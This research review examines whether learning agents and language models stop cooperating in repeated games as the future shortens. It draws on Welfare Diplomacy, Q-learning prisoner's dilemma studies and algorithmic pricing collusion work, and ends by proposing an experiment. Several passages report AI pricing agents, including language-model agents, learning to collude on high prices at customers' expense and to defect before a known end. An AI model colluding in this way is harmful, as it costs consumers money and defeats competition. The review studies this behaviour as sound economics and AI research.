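lechmazur's *Multi-Agent Step Race Benchmark* lets players share a partial win if they cross the finish line together. They talk in public, then each secretly chooses to move 1, 3 or 5 steps, and players who choose the same number don't move at all. Allies can therefore finish together only if they trust each other to choose different numbers. If a shared finish is worth no more than half a win, though, this game has the same weakness as an even draw.

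*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of Diplomacy more thoroughly. Each year, players earn points equal to the number of supply centres they hold minus the number of military units they keep. A country with five centres earns four points if it keeps one unit and none if it keeps five. The game ends after a fixed number of years. Each player tries to collect as many points as possible, whatever the others have, so everyone can do well if everyone disarms.

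Language models seized fewer centres from each other under these rules than in standard Diplomacy. This suggests that the standard rules cause much of the conflict, although the models also received different instructions in the two games. The best of these models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, earned many points by disarming together, but they were easy to exploit.

A known end to the game is still a danger even when nobody has to lose. Mukobi and colleagues analysed a simplified version with at least six players and found that all of them could safely disarm in almost any year, because the others would punish anyone who rearmed. The exception was two years before the end, when a player could rearm and seize its neighbours' undefended centres before they could retaliate.

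## Whether learning agents stop cooperating as the future shrinks

Language models learn from human text, so they may cooperate because people in that text do. Simpler learning agents start with no knowledge of a game and learn only from the rewards they receive. If they learn to cooperate while cooperation earns them more reward, they might stop when it no longer does, or carry on out of habit. Most experiments train new agents for each set of conditions, so they show what agents learn when the future counts for less, but not whether agents that already cooperate would stop.

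### Learning from rewards

Many of these experiments use Q-learning, a method from 1989. The agent keeps a table with an entry for each action in each situation, where a situation might be what both players did in the last round. The entry estimates the total reward that will follow from the action, with later rewards weighted by β. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes picks one at random in case it turns out better. After each round, it calculates a new estimate for the action it took by adding the reward it just received to β times the highest entry for its new situation. It then moves the action's entry part of the way towards this estimate, with the learning rate determining how far.

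With the usual payoffs, a β of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.15, an agent might start with an entry of 20 for cooperating after mutual cooperation. If both players cooperate again, the agent gets 3 and returns to the same situation. The new estimate is 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, so the entry rises by 15% of the difference, to 20.15. If both keep cooperating, the entry approaches 30, the value of permanent cooperation. If the partner plays grim trigger, the entry for defecting approaches 14. The agent can therefore learn to prefer cooperation without any model of why its partner cooperates. But it updates only the entry for the action it chose, so its estimate for an action it hasn't tried for a while can be badly outdated.

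### How agents can learn to defect before a known end

Now suppose matches last ten rounds and the table also records the round number. Nothing follows round ten, so one agent eventually learns that defecting on a cooperator in that round pays 5 instead of 3. Its partner gets 0 and learns to defect in round ten too, for a payoff of 1. The partner then gets 1 in round ten whatever it does in round nine, so it learns to defect in round nine as well. Defection can spread back to round one in this way, although neither agent reasons backwards.

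An agent that cannot see the round number uses the same entries in round two and round ten. Nine of the ten rounds are followed by another, so it learns roughly as if β were 0.9. It cannot learn to defect only at the end unless it has some other sign that the end is near.

*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) tested learning agents in a market with a known end. Two airlines sold seats on the same route over 20 periods, and could cooperate by keeping prices high at their customers' expense. The agents were of two types: DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table, and PPO, which adjusts its behaviour directly. Late in training, the DQN agents reached 0.23 and the PPO agents 0.43 on a scale from 0 for competitive profits to 1 for monopoly profits.

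The DQN agents raised their prices during the sale and undercut each other near the end, but defection did not spread back to the start. Gemini 3 Pro similarly cooperated until the last round in Affonso's games. The PPO agents gradually undercut each other but were still charging collusive prices in the last period. Both types colluded more when the sale was longer. Backward induction does not predict this effect, but it makes sense if agents rarely discover the whole chain of defections by trial and error.

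Hiding the period number slightly reduced collusion, to 0.19 for DQN and 0.36 for PPO, although an increase might have been expected. The agents could apparently still see how many of their own seats remained, and could have used this to estimate how close departure was.

### When cooperation pays less

The clearest evidence on payoffs comes from Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*. Pairs of Q-learning agents played a prisoner's dilemma with no last round, in which mutual defection paid 25, defecting on a cooperator paid 50 and cooperating with a defector paid 12. The experimenters varied β from 0.5 to 0.95 and the reward for mutual cooperation from 32 to 48:

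| Reward for mutual cooperation | Gain over mutual defection | Temptation | Minimum β for grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **32** | 7 | 18 | 0.72 |
| **40** | 15 | 10 | 0.40 |
| **48** | 23 | 2 | 0.08 |

They trained 1,000 pairs for each combination of settings, until neither agent had changed its strategy for a billion rounds. Cooperation generally rose with both β and the reward, and there was none when β was below the minimum. But a β above the minimum was often not enough. With a reward of 40 and a β of 0.75, where cooperation was well worthwhile, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the agents less than 3%. A lower reward both reduces the gains from cooperation and increases the temptation to defect, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

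An earlier result also links cooperation to payoffs. Leibo and colleagues found in 2017 that independently trained agents became less cooperative as shared resources grew scarcer, as Sun, Pieroth and colleagues report in *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives*.

Some of the strategies that Kasberger and colleagues' agents learned seem more accidental than calculated. When the reward was 48 and β was at least 0.9, agents with a one-round memory most often learned to cooperate only after a round in which both players defected. Two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they average 36.5 a round when they could get 48 by always cooperating. Either could also get 50 instead of 48 by defecting when the other cooperates, and the cycle would continue.

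Outdated estimates can explain this. While both agents defect, the entry for defecting may fall below the entry for cooperating, which neither has tried recently. If both then switch at about the same time, each gets 48, and the table records cooperation as a success.

Other agents learned to always defect, to play tit for tat, or to cooperate whenever both players had made the same choice in the last round. They almost never learned grim trigger, which people often use. More random exploration during training made the agents more cooperative than people in some of the easiest games, but not in the harder ones. The language model GPT-3.5 cooperated about 75% to 80% of the time regardless of β and the reward.

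### Pricing agents with less patience

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning agents set prices for two competing firms, with each agent able to see both firms' last prices. With a β of 0.95, the agents earned about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. This share fell smoothly as β fell, to 16% at a β of 0.35. Little collusion was left at that point, because the agents had only 15 prices to choose from, and rounding alone could have produced a share of up to 12%.

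When β fell further, however, profits rose slightly, which the theory of repeated games does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect this happened because β also affects how quickly an agent replaces old information. In their approximation, the weight on new information is the learning rate times 1 − β. At a learning rate of 0.15, that weight is 0.0075 when β is 0.95 and 0.0975, or 13 times as high, when β is 0.35. Agents with a low β may therefore cooperate less in part because they learn differently.

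A fall in cooperation at low β is not enough to show that agents had been cooperating for the sake of later rewards, because it also occurs in agents with no memory. Such agents cannot punish a defection, so concern about a partner's later response cannot be what makes them cooperate. Yet in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), they cooperated much of the time in a prisoner's dilemma when the joint gains were large. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) found that when the gains were smaller, lowering β from 0.99 to 0.01 substantially reduced their cooperation. Memory was probably important in Calvano and colleagues' market, though, since agents without it made only modest extra profits there.

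### Punishment or habit

Calvano and colleagues believed their agents kept prices high because the agents had learned to punish defection. When they forced one agent to undercut the other for one period, the other agent cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The undercutting agent lost money in more than 95% of cases.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated this test on 1,024 pairs after switching off learning. They saw the same response to a price cut, but in 960 pairs the rival also lowered its price after a forced price increase. They calculated that the most profitable response to each agent's fixed strategy would have raised profits by 17.5% on average, but the agents had never found it. Only one pair was in a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent could gain by changing its behaviour,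 whereas Calvano and colleagues had found that about half of their pairs were. The two studies trained their agents somewhat differently, so the 17.5% figure may not apply to both.

On this evidence, many of the agents cooperated because they had not discovered how to profit from defecting. Such an agent may keep cooperating after it no longer benefits from doing so, as would an agent that valued cooperation for its own sake, but only until it happens to try defecting and finds that it does better.

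Collusion also depended on the partner. It fell by 80% when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from separate training runs. Calvano and colleagues had left learning on in a similar test, and collusion partly recovered after tens of thousands of periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also cite a 2022 study by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which agents that could see only their own last price kept colluding with new partners. Unfamiliar behaviour did not disrupt these agents because they could not react to it.

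Other learning methods may produce real deterrence. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), newer algorithms could learn punishments that made defection unprofitable, at least in successful runs.

### Agents that influence what their partners learn

A Q-learning agent treats its partner as part of the environment. In opponent shaping, an agent considers how its behaviour will change what its partner learns. It might accept a loss now to teach the partner that cooperation brings higher rewards. It therefore has a reason to cooperate in the last round of a match if the two will play another match, but not if that match is their last. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that opponent shaping could strengthen collusion in markets with a fixed end, but leave this to future work.

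Sun and colleagues studied a related method in which agents pay each other to cooperate and take the partner's learning into account when they adjust the payments. They proved that two agents that start out alike will settle on mutual cooperation if

learning rate × (R − S)/(1 − β) ≥ 1,

where R is the payoff from mutual cooperation and S is the payoff from cooperating with a defector. If the condition fails, the probability of cooperation does not settle at 1. With R = 3, S = 0 and a learning rate of 0.05, β must be at least 0.85. With a learning rate of 0.1, it need only be 0.70. The point at which a shrinking future ends stable cooperation therefore depends on how fast the agents learn, even if the payoffs stay the same.

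### Changing the payoffs after training

Agents can learn to respond to changing payoffs if they see the changes during training. The pricing agents in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) could see the level of demand. They colluded overall, but charged close to competitive prices when demand was high, which is when a firm can gain the most by undercutting. This result does not show how they would behave under conditions they had not encountered in training.

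*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) came closer to testing that. Its pretrained agents met partners whose strategies and costs could differ from those in training. Q-learning agents colluded less when they had fewer rounds together, probably because they had less time to adapt, since they did not know when the game would end. Collusion also fell substantially when the two firms had different costs and chose their strategies rationally. But the agents had new partners as well as new costs, and a new partner alone can disrupt collusion. Language-model agents that had colluded more before the test tended to keep colluding or resume it, even after a partner had exploited them.

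None of these experiments kept a cooperating pair together and changed only the payoffs or β, which would be the most direct test of whether cooperation outlasts its gains. Perhaps nobody has run this test. Experimenters could train pairs in Kasberger and colleagues' game with a reward of 40 and a β of 0.95, select those that cooperate steadily, and then lower β to 0.3, below the minimum of 0.40.

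With learning switched off, an ordinary Q-learning agent would continue as before, because its moves depend only on what happened in recent rounds. The result would be informative only if the agent could see the current β, much as a language model can read in its prompt that a contract is about to end. Experimenters could train such agents at various high values of β and then show them a β of 0.3 for the first time.

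With learning switched on, an agent's first defection would be easy to misread as a sign that it has learned that defection pays. Suppose both agents cooperate whenever they made the same choice in the last round. After long training, the entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation is 800 and the entry for defecting is about 796. At a learning rate of 0.15, a single round with the new β lowers the entry for cooperating to 722. The agent defects in the next round only because the entry for defecting has not yet been corrected and is still 796.

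Experimenters would therefore have to wait until the estimates settled, then compare the agents with new ones trained at a β of 0.3 from the start. If the original agents still cooperated more, their habit of cooperating would have persisted after the gains ended. Repeating the test with a learning rate of about 0.011 after the change would keep the weight on new information the same, which would rule out a change in that weight as the explanation. Experimenters should also vary the amount of random exploration, since an agent that never tries defecting cannot learn that it brings a higher reward.

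A final version could lower β gradually and then raise it again. Agents whose cooperation depends only on current gains should stop and restart cooperating at about the same value of β. If cooperation is partly a habit, they should stop at a lower value than the one at which they restart.
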